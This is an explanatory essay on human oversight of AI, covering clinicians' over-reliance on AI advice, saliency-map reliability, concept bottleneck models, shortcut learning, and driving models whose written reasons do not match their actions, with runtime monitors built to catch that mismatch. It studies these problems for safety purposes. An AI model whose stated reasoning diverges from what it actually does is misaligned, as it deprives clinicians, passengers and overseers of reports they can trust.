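Waymo has also updated its software with information about power cuts so that the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", which presumably means asking remote agents for help less often. This deals with the backlog better than hiring does, because requests rise less steeply as more traffic lights fail. But it also removes a human check at junctions where a wrong decision could cause a collision. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often agents used to stop cars from going at the wrong moment, which Waymo hasn't published.

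## Reviewing AI output in the clinic

A clinician reviewing AI output is better placed than a remote agent assisting a stopped robotaxi, because the clinician can examine the scan or patient directly and usually has time to look twice. But doctors sometimes give up a correct answer because the AI output contradicts it.

### Image findings, alarms and drafts

Suppose nodule-detection software circles a spot on a chest scan. The radiologist scrolls through the neighbouring slices to see whether the spot is part of a blood vessel, compares it with an earlier scan, and accepts or dismisses the mark. The radiologist then needs to search the rest of the lungs as carefully as if the software had marked nothing. This search is easy to neglect, and the radiology report doesn't show whether it was thorough.

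Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down when they produce many false marks. Accurate software makes it harder for radiologists to stay alert, as it does for Level 2 drivers. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) describes a study at Northwell Health, a US hospital group, of Aidoc software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The software agreed with radiologists on 97.8 percent of 32,501 scans, so they would have met a disagreement about once in 45 scans. The agreement rate doesn't measure accuracy, because a clot that both missed counts as a match.

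A nurse who gets a sepsis alarm has no image to check, so the nurse examines the patient, looks for a source of infection, reads the latest blood results and decides whether to call a doctor. A mistyped blood pressure can trigger the alarm, and the nurse can't tell that from the score alone. After enough false alarms, staff respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue. Censinet, a company that sells risk-management software to hospitals, reports that doctors ignore 90 to 96 percent of decision-support alerts, though this figure is second-hand and deserves some caution. Ignoring most alarms isn't necessarily a mistake when about eight in nine are false, as with Epic's sepsis model. The danger is that doctors may also dismiss true alarms, which the overall rate doesn't measure.

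A radiologist reviewing an AI-drafted report has to check for both false findings and omissions. If the draft mentions fluid around the left lung, the radiologist can check that spot. But to find something the draft left out, the radiologist has to read the whole scan as if there were no draft, which takes about as long as an ordinary reading. A large time saving is therefore a reason to ask whether radiologists are still reading the whole scan. Morton's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* reports a more modest gain from a Northwestern University study of drafted X-ray reports, in which documentation became 15.5 percent more efficient with no loss of clinical accuracy.

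### Forty heart sounds

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when an AI system gets worse. The researchers asked each of 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The participants read that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but the researchers had chosen its answers, which were right for 90 percent of the first ten sounds, then 60 percent, 50 percent and finally none.

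The participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Half the sounds in each block were normal, so guessing at random would have scored about 50 percent. Anyone who realised that the AI was now always wrong could have scored 100 percent by reversing its answers. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed it.

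In the first block, participants made the opposite error of rejecting correct advice. They would have scored 90 percent by copying the AI, but they scored 81 percent. This means they rejected between 10 and 21 percent of its correct advice, depending on how often they caught its one mistake.

Half the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and it is meant to make people defend an opinion they have already formed. It didn't improve accuracy. In the last block this group scored 52 percent, compared with 65 percent for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Their initial answers had not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so they had often been right and then changed their answer. But with 24 people in each group, a rough 95 percent interval for the 13-point gap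 runs from −2 to 27 points, which is too wide to conclude that judging first reduces accuracy.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Consistent with this, people's confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI.

A product that is always wrong is unrealistic, and real doctors can examine the patient. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was broken. The AI's answer seems a more likely cause of the drop than this mismatch, because participants who judged before seeing the answer had the same mismatched material and did about as well as in earlier blocks. A fairer objection is that participants had little to learn from, since each trial ended with their own ratings rather than the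 correct diagnosis.

### When outcomes contradict the AI

In two online experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 223 doctors each treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the doctor saw whether the patient recovered and so could learn from the outcome.

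| | Experiment 1: drug works | Experiment 2: drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "less sensitive" | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

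In the first experiment, the doctors withheld a good drug from 44 percent of the patients with the less favourable label. In the second, they came to believe that a useless drug worked, and worked better in the patients the AI had picked out.

The doctors' own choices helped to hide the error. In the first experiment, an average doctor treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. Recoveries in the two groups would then be roughly:

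- "highly sensitive": 27 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.2 ≈ 19.5
- "less sensitive": 17 × 0.7 + 13 × 0.2 ≈ 14.5

As the AI had predicted, more patients recovered in the group with the better label, but only because more of them got the drug. A doctor would have had to compare the treated patients in each group to discover the mistake. A hospital where staff act on a risk score can make the same mistake.

The task was artificial because the doctors had no medical history, and they reported their own profession in an online survey. The study also lacked a comparison with labels from a human colleague, so the effect may have little to do with AI. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) had made that comparison with chest X-rays. Wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

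According to *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), experienced physicians in a 2004 study of mammograms failed to overrule incorrect computer advice in 33 to 48 percent of cases.

### Drafts that reduced errors

Other studies have found that AI makes clinicians more accurate. Radiologists using AI found more cancers in the MASAI trial. In an analysis of 43 clinical trials, doctors found more polyps when AI assisted a colonoscopy, according to Knowable Magazine.

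Aidoc announced a preliminary study of First Read, its software for drafting radiology reports, in Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray reports for discrepancies that were likely to matter clinically, without knowing which reports their colleagues had written with First Read.

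| | With First Read | Without it | Fewer per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 2.4% | 4.4% | 20 |
| Chest X-ray | 3.3% | 4.8% | 15 |

These would be worthwhile improvements, and hiding the use of AI from the reviewers prevents their opinions of it from affecting the scores. But hiding it doesn't ensure that the two sets of scans were equally difficult or that equally good radiologists read them. If radiologists used First Read mainly for routine scans, the software could appear to prevent errors even if it did nothing. Aidoc also has a stake in the result. The product remains investigational, and the designation reported in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) is meant to speed up the FDA's review and is not an approval.

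### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once one asks how often the AI was wrong. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 80 percent of cases, correct advice raises this to 92 percent, and wrong advice lowers it to 50 percent. If the advice is correct 95 percent of the time, the doctor's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 90 percent. The same doctor does much worse with less accurate systems:

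| AI advice that is correct | Doctor's accuracy with AI | Doctor's accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 71% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 71% | 80% |

The AI in the heart-sound experiment was right half the time on average, and the labels that Vinas and colleagues used had no value. Such experiments mainly measure how accurate doctors are when they receive bad advice. A study of a good product in normal use measures their accuracy across all the advice they receive, little of which is bad. It is therefore quite possible that First Read reduces errors overall while radiologists still accept most of its mistakes.

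The danger is that a good product can get worse. If the new CT scanner reduces the nodule software's accuracy from 95 percent to 60 percent, the accuracy of the doctor in the example drops to 75 percent, which is lower than the doctor's accuracy alone. The heart-sound experiment suggests that few doctors would notice.

Artificial tasks probably exaggerate the effect of bad advice, because clinicians in practice can consult the patient, earlier scans and colleagues. But they are also tired and interrupted, which increases the effect. Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who studies how radiologists use AI, told AJMC (2026), a health-care news site, that incorrect AI output can make radiologists misread cases they had read correctly without it.

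### Remedies

Asking clinicians for their own judgement before they see the AI's output is the most popular remedy, but the heart-sound experiment is serious evidence against it. Clinicians may still do better with images they know well, or with training for the role. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that forming an independent opinion may help preserve diagnostic skill, though it takes some time.

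Training alone doesn't solve the problem. The newsletter AI-Rx describes a trial in which 44 physicians completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to spot its errors, and then diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the suggestions, and those physicians still tended to follow the AI. Everyone in the trial had the training, so it can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse, and the newsletter goes too far in concluding that better education isn't the answer.

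Displaying the system's confidence could direct attention to doubtful cases. Schlicker and colleagues recommend something similar but didn't test it. The closest evidence is the finding that people do better on some tasks when conformal prediction gives them a short list of likely answers to choose from. However, a display helps only if the system's confidence is lower when it is wrong, which may not be true for images from a new scanner.

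Second readers have a longer record, since European breast screening relies on them. Their value depends on whether they make their mistakes independently of the first reader. If two radiologists each miss 20 percent of cancers independently, together they miss 4 percent. If first seeing that the software has marked nothing raises each radiologist's miss rate to 40 percent, together they miss at least 16 percent. A second reader is therefore considerably more useful if they haven't seen the AI's output.

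The software can be the second reader. Some people interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* worried about having to cross-check every area that an AI highlights, and preferred software that checks a clinician's finished work. The clinician's first reading is then free of the AI's influence, but the AI can still influence the final answer, as it did for the heart-sound participants who judged before seeing its output.

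With alarms, a hospital has to consider the staff's response as well as the model's sensitivity:

share of cases caught = sensitivity × share of true alarms that staff act on

A hospital can catch more sepsis cases with fewer alarms if staff act on a larger share of them. If a model detects 82 percent of cases and staff act on half of the true alarms, the hospital catches 41 percent of cases. If a higher alarm threshold lowers sensitivity to 60 percent but staff act on 80 percent of true alarms, the hospital catches 48 percent. These response rates are assumptions, and if staff acted on only 60 percent of true alarms after the change, the hospital would catch 36 percent, fewer than before. The hospital should therefore measure the response rate on its own wards before and after it changes the threshold.

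### Loss of skill

A reviewer can correct a system only if they can do some of its work themselves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined whether doctors who routinely use AI get worse without it. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The 95 percent confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

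Something other than lost skill may explain it, though. The study was observational, and its before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes. The centres were much busier in the second period, with nearly 1,400 colonoscopies including those that used AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only about 25 percent of patients, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier, although trials of AI-assisted colonoscopy suggest the rate should have risen. Lost skill might account for part of this, but so might a heavier workload or patients with fewer adenomas.

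Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to draw a box on the screen, a habit that could fade quickly once the box is gone. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then test them all without it.

Trainees may be at greater risk, because they could come to depend on AI before they have learned to work without it. *AI in medicine* (2026), a review of research on the loss of medical expertise, warns that changes in workflow can leave trainees with fewer cases to learn from. The Polish study can't show whether trainees are at greater risk, because all the doctors in it were experienced.

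### Malpractice and the direction of overrides

Doctors also have to consider how a court will judge them if they disagree with the AI and turn out to be wrong. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments by Bernstein's team, first published in 2025, in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist dismissed it, 72.9 percent of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7 percent in the lung cancer case. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist or when they learned how often the AI was wrong.

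In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on chemotherapy dose. They rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults | German doctors | German adults |
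|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

Every group gave its lowest rating to rejecting standard advice. Doctors would face some of that penalty even without AI, because they departed from standard care. But accepting a non-standard dose also departs from standard care, and US adults and German doctors rated that decision significantly higher, so the AI's support seems to have served as an excuse. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting it got similar ratings. A doctor who wants to avoid blame therefore gains by accepting standard advice and loses nothing by accepting non-standard advice. However, the differences are small, and rating a short story is quite different from reaching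 a verdict.

For radiologists, the pressure applies mainly to positive findings. A radiologist who dismisses a correct flag may be sued, whereas accepting a false one usually leads only to an unnecessary scan. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently with the images. A patient's lawyer could therefore find a dismissed flag years later. If a radiologist would normally dismiss 81 flags, one of which is a real cancer, ordering a follow-up for all of them would find that cancer but also lead to 80 unnecessary scans. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the disease and the scan, and fear of a lawsuit is a poor basis for deciding. Following up every flag also doesn't help find cancers the AI misses.

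Bernstein and colleagues tested a possible protection in a second study, with 282 mock jurors. The share who sided with the patient was about 22 percentage points lower when the radiologist had read the scan twice, first without the AI and then with it, rather than once. This is much the same procedure as judging first, which didn't improve accuracy in the heart-sound experiment, so a hospital could reduce its doctors' legal risk without making patients any safer. According to AJMC, nobody knows whether the second reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the finding too.

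*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, called in November for laws to protect doctors who use AI as intended, and to hold hospitals and others responsible when they require its use. In an Alabama case over a patient's death, the developer of a heart-screening tool escaped liability because its licence left the final decision to doctors. The association has a good argument where doctors can't check the software's inputs or refuse to use it, because they then lack the knowledge and power to oversee it effectively. A complete shield would be harder to justify, because doctors who face no liability for signing an AI draft have less reason to check the scan themselves.

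A hospital can also notice a failing system more easily than a single radiologist can. Suppose the nodule software normally flags 12 percent of scans, and the new scanner reduces this to 8 percent. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day would see about four flags instead of six, which could easily be chance. Over 2,000 scans, the hospital would see about 160 instead of 240, a drop that would almost never happen by chance.

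## Using explanations to judge an output

A hospital that notices the drop in flags knows its nodule software has got worse, but the radiologist still has to decide whether to trust the software's mark on the next scan. Developers try to help by showing why the software produced an output, for example with a coloured map over the image or a short written explanation.

### What a useful explanation does

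A useful explanation makes people more likely to accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones, whereas a merely persuasive one makes them more likely to accept both. Usefulness also differs from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the calculation the model made. For example, a printout of every weight would be completely faithful but would not help a radiologist judge the output.

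Suppose a radiologist accepts 90 percent of correct outputs and 50 percent of wrong ones, and a persuasive explanation raises these shares to 98 and 70 percent. If 900 of 1,000 outputs are correct, the radiologist's mistakes are:

- without the explanation: 90 correct outputs rejected + 50 wrong ones accepted = 140
- with the explanation: 18 correct outputs rejected + 70 wrong ones accepted = 88

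The explanation has made the radiologist worse at catching errors, yet a study would report an improvement. If a new scanner then makes half the outputs wrong, the same explanation raises the radiologist's mistakes from 300 to 360. A trial therefore has to include wrong outputs and report the results for them separately.

Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, reviewed 13 studies and found that researchers most often measured users' own perceptions, trust and attitudes. These measures don't show whether users judged an output correctly, because high trust is a good result only if the output is reliable.

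### How a saliency map works

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how fast the model's score *S* changes when one pixel *x*ᵢ changes slightly:

saliency of pixel *i* = ∂*S* / ∂*x*ᵢ

If a model has two input pixels and the score *S* = 3*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂, the gradients are 3 and 0.5, so the map shows the first pixel six times as brightly as the second. In a real network, software computes the gradients by working backwards from the score through the layers. Training uses the same procedure to find the effect of each weight.

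Another common method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness. If *x*₁ is 0.1 and *x*₂ is 0.9, the results are 0.3 and 0.45, so the second pixel now looks more important. Both maps are correct. The first shows which pixel the score is most sensitive to, and the second shows how much each pixel contributed to the score. A radiologist can't tell from a coloured patch which of these it represents. The map shows only location, so the radiologist also can't tell whether the model took the patch for a nodule or a blood vessel.

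### Maps that ignore the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the map at each step. This erases what the network learned, so a map that stays the same can't be showing it.

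Plain gradient maps changed, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses the gradients at a late layer and gives a coarser picture. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, did not change. With some other methods, the numbers in the map changed a great deal, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced similar pictures.

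In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. They point out that if a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same saliency map as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map could not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis. Researchers had already used guided backpropagation, one way of making these maps, in software that finds shadows in ultrasound images. The risk of being misled seems particularly high in medicine, because a map that merely traces edges on a chest X-ray would outline the ribs and heart and look anatomically sensible.

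*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) made the check harder to interpret by showing that its result depends on the images and the task. When only one of several objects in an image determined the answer, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. Researchers still use the original check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a newer type of image network. A method that fails on the task at hand is a poor choice for finding a model's mistakes. But passing shows only that the map depends on the model's weights, and such a map may still not help anyone reject a wrong output.

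### Correcting a finding on a knee X-ray

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named findings from an image and then calculates the diagnosis from those findings alone, which gives a clinician something more specific to check. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that grades knee arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Its typical error was 0.42 of a grade, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network, so the extra step did not reduce accuracy.

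Here is a simplified version with two findings and invented numbers:

grade = 0.6 × narrowing + 0.5 × bone spurs

Suppose the model scores narrowing as 1 and bone spurs as 2, which gives a grade of 1.6. The clinician sees on the X-ray that the supposed spur is an artefact of the image and changes the spur score to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.6. With a saliency map, the clinician might have noticed that the model was using that part of the knee, but would have had no way to correct the error.

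Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's findings with the ones radiologists had recorded. Replacing two of the ten findings reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No clinician took part, so this is closer to the best possible result than to what would happen in ordinary clinical use, where people will miss some wrong findings and change some right ones.

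Corrections can also fail. In one version, the researchers trained the network to predict the grade accurately at the expense of the findings, and correcting the findings then slightly increased the error in the grade. The number labelled "bone spurs" no longer corresponded closely to bone spurs. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) raises the general question of whether the findings in such models correspond to their labels. Accurate findings on test data don't settle this, because the model may have learned a shortcut that works on the test data too.

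The developer also has to choose the findings in advance and pay someone to label them. If the list leaves out something important, the model can't use it. A direct route from the image to the grade would solve that problem, but a mistaken finding of a bone spur could then still affect the grade through that route after the clinician had corrected it.

### Explanations for a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the best test of explanations on clinicians, an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, saw their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes.

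Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI and six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased made the other three. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned about half the clinicians to see a heatmap, a kind of saliency map, with each prediction. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

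| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmap recovered only 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased model (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmap may have helped, but even at the top of that range, the clinicians would have done about 4 points worse than with no AI.

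The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age, so unfaithful heatmaps don't seem to have been the main problem. In a case shown by Michigan Engineering, the highlighted areas were outside the lungs and the patient didn't have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway. To benefit from the heatmap, a clinician had to work out that highlighted bones meant the model was using age, and that its prediction was therefore worthless. Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67 percent of participants didn't know models could be systematically biased, so training might help. But these clinicians had the chance to review the model's reasoning, as the FDA recommends, and made little use of it.

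*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with the prediction, and 88.5 percent with the saliency map added. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it might be due to seeing the same scan a third time.

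*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit, but the researchers used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so an explanation that simply persuaded people to agree would have improved accuracy. The same objection applies to a survey, described in the systematic review, in which 97 clinicians rated GradCAM maps as understandable and trustworthy.

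### Cars that state their reasons

Some experimental driving models write a sentence, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side", before they plan a path. Engineers call them vision-language-action models because they take in camera images and produce both text and movement. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The model takes 99 milliseconds to produce each plan, including 70 to write the text.

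NVIDIA measured whether the text and the path agreed by translating both into simple actions, such as "stop" or "steer left". A pair scored 1 if the actions matched in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. Agreement averaged 0.62 after ordinary training. When NVIDIA then rewarded the model only for well-reasoned text, the quality of the text rose from 3.1 to 4.5 on a scale of 0 to 5, but agreement with the path fell to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised agreement to 0.85 without making the text worse.

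However, text and path can agree without the text influencing the path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) argues that agreement is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. To test for influence, researchers change the text and see whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with several models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. The table gives their results on one set of real driving scenes. The last two columns give the change in the path as a percentage of the change caused by blanking the cameras, after subtracting the effect of merely rewording the text.

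| Model | Path went in the stated direction, left or right | Effect of changing the stated decision | Effect of deleting the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 10% | 26% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 15% | 7% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 | 19% | 0.2% |

AutoVLA usually went in the direction given in its text, but deleting the text changed its path more than changing the decision in the text did. Its path seems to depend more on whether text is present than on what the text means. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of its text, but its stated direction predicted where it would go no better than a coin toss.

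That last result may be too harsh. Manalu and colleagues judged the direction by the side on which the path ended, apparently without allowing for bends in the road. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example in which Alpamayo 1.5's stated action was a nudge to the left, but the path ended 6.6 metres to the right. The lane curved right, and the car had moved left within it.

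*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Uber, also found that a model's text can agree closely with its driving without the meaning of the text having much influence on it. The study tested three models in a simulator, and ORION's text agreed best with its driving. Yet when the researchers replaced that text with the word "depicts" repeated many times, ORION shortened its planned path almost twice as much as it did for a coherent text about braking. Alpamayo 1.5 had lower agreement, but its text did affect its driving. On an empty road, inserting text about a car made it travel 20 metres less in about six seconds. The researchers regard this effect as an upper limit, because the simulator's images were unlike those in Alpamayo's training data and may have made it rely more on the text.

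### Checking the reasons in real time

A passenger or remote agent can't read and judge ten explanations a second, so a live check would need a runtime monitor, separate software that watches the system during use. Yu and colleagues built several for Alpamayo 1.5. They first examined 150 of its statements by hand and rejected 50 as unreliable. Of these, 43 included a claim that the images didn't support, such as saying a vehicle was ahead when it was in the next lane.

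For the other 100 statements, 26 paths didn't match the text. Seven of these 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is a warning sign, though most mismatched paths were safe. The best monitor used another AI model, which received the text, the path and the car's position in its lane. It caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matching paths. When used to detect unsafe paths, it caught 7 of the 9 but also flagged 18 of the 91 safe ones.

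Speed is another obstacle, because the car makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds. A monitor that used a large language model typically took 3.75 seconds per check, during which the car would make about 38 plans. A monitor that used a model designed to return probabilities without writing text took 0.102 seconds, which is almost fast enough, but it wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 matching paths. Waiting for two alarms in a row makes false alarms rarer, but in a test with another monitor it reduced the share of mismatches caught from 88 to 60 percent.

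These monitors also depend on someone having already removed the unreliable statements, which nobody can do in a moving car. If the model reports a vehicle that isn't there and brakes for it, the text and the path match. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes a system that could help by estimating, from the images and the first part of the text, whether the reasoning will be correct. Yu and colleagues tested their monitors only on recorded plans, so it is unknown whether acting on the alarms would make a car safer. NVIDIA has since released a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, which may behave differently. For now, a more realistic use is to pick out recorded plans for engineers to review, where a false alarm takes up a few minutes of someone's time.

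### Confidence scores and deferral

A system can also estimate how likely its output is to be right and pass doubtful cases to a person. Engineers call this deferral. It doesn't require anyone to interpret an explanation, and a radiologist can read the scan without seeing the software's answer.

Deferral works only if the confidence scores are well calibrated. Suppose the nodule software is 95 percent confident about 800 scans and 70 percent confident about another 200. If these figures are accurate, the software alone would make 40 + 60 = 100 errors. The hospital gives the 200 doubtful scans to a radiologist who is right 90 percent of the time. After the new scanner arrives, the software is right on only 85 percent of the 800 scans but still reports 95 percent confidence.

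| | Scans | Errors with accurate confidence | Errors with the new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides | 800 | 40 | 120 |
| Radiologist decides | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 140 |

At first, deferring a fifth of the scans to a radiologist cuts errors by 40 percent. After the change, the software still defers the same 200 scans, and all the extra errors are in scans nobody reads. A random sample of 100 unread scans would contain about 15 errors where the hospital expected 5, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

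A shortcut can cause the same problem even when the scanner hasn't changed. A model that has learned to predict pneumonia from age may be most confident about the oldest patients, so it would rarely defer the cases it gets wrong because it relies on age. The hospital should compare confidence with accuracy within each age group as well as overall.

Self-driving cars already use a form of deferral when they request remote assistance. At high speed, low confidence has to trigger an action the car can take by itself, such as slowing down.

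## Finding what causes an unsafe output

People need to know why software misread a scan before they can choose a repair, and they usually have to start from a single bad case. The software can use a low confidence score to refer a doubtful scan to a radiologist, but the score doesn't identify the cause of an error.

### From one wrong output to a cause

Suppose the nodule software fails to flag a nodule that a radiologist finds on a later scan. The hospital and the developer could investigate in five steps:

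1. Preserve the record. They save the scan exactly as the software received it, the software version, its settings and score, and what the first radiologist saw and did. An update or a routine deletion can destroy this evidence.
2. Reproduce the failure. They run the saved scan through the same version. If the software now flags the nodule, something outside the model was different the first time, such as a damaged file.
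3. Gather similar cases, including ones the software got right. One miss may be bad luck, but 12 misses among 60 similar nodules is a pattern if the software normally misses 1 in 20.
4. Change one factor at a time and see whether the error disappears.
5. Decide whether the cause lies in the sensor, the data, the model, the rules around it or the people using it.

The fourth step does most of the work. In this case, the changes might be:

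| Change | If the hospital then catches the nodule, suspect |
|---|---|
| Process the scanner's raw data with the old smoothing setting | The sensor or its settings |
| Train the same network again with more nodules of this kind | The training data |
| Train a different kind of network on the same data | The model's design |
| Lower the score at which the software flags a nodule | The rules around the model |
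| Ask radiologists to read the scan without the software's output | The way people use the output |

More than one change may prevent the same harm. In the Tempe crash, either steadier classification of the pedestrian or an attentive operator could have prevented the death. Investigations therefore often identify several possible repairs and no single cause.

When a car runs a red light, engineers can replay the camera recording and check what each part of the software passed to the next. Suppose the detector reported a green light. The engineers change that message to "red" and rerun the planner. If the car now plans to stop, the detector was at fault. If it still plans to cross, the planner has a problem too. Some newer cars use an end-to-end model, a single network that turns camera images directly into a planned path. Such a model may have no separate message about the traffic light for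 engineers to read or change.

### Networks that recognised the hospital

Changing one factor at a time can also reveal a shortcut in a whole training set. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health. The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

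Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2 percent of the NIH ones. As a result, about 91 percent of all the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of those without it came from the NIH. A program could ignore the image, give every Mount Sinai X-ray the higher score, and still have an AUC of roughly:

(0.91 + 0.80) / 2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried this. They also trained a network to recognise where an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 percent of the images from each place. So the X-rays contained information about their origin that the pneumonia network could have used, though this doesn't prove that it did.

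To test that, the researchers built several training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each place. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 percent and changed only how the cases were divided between the two places. When both places had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did on X-rays from those two places. When one had about ten times the rate of the other, the network did better on X-rays from the two places but not in Indiana, as one would expect if it had learned to recognise the hospital. The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but the improvement on X-rays from the two places is hard to explain another way.

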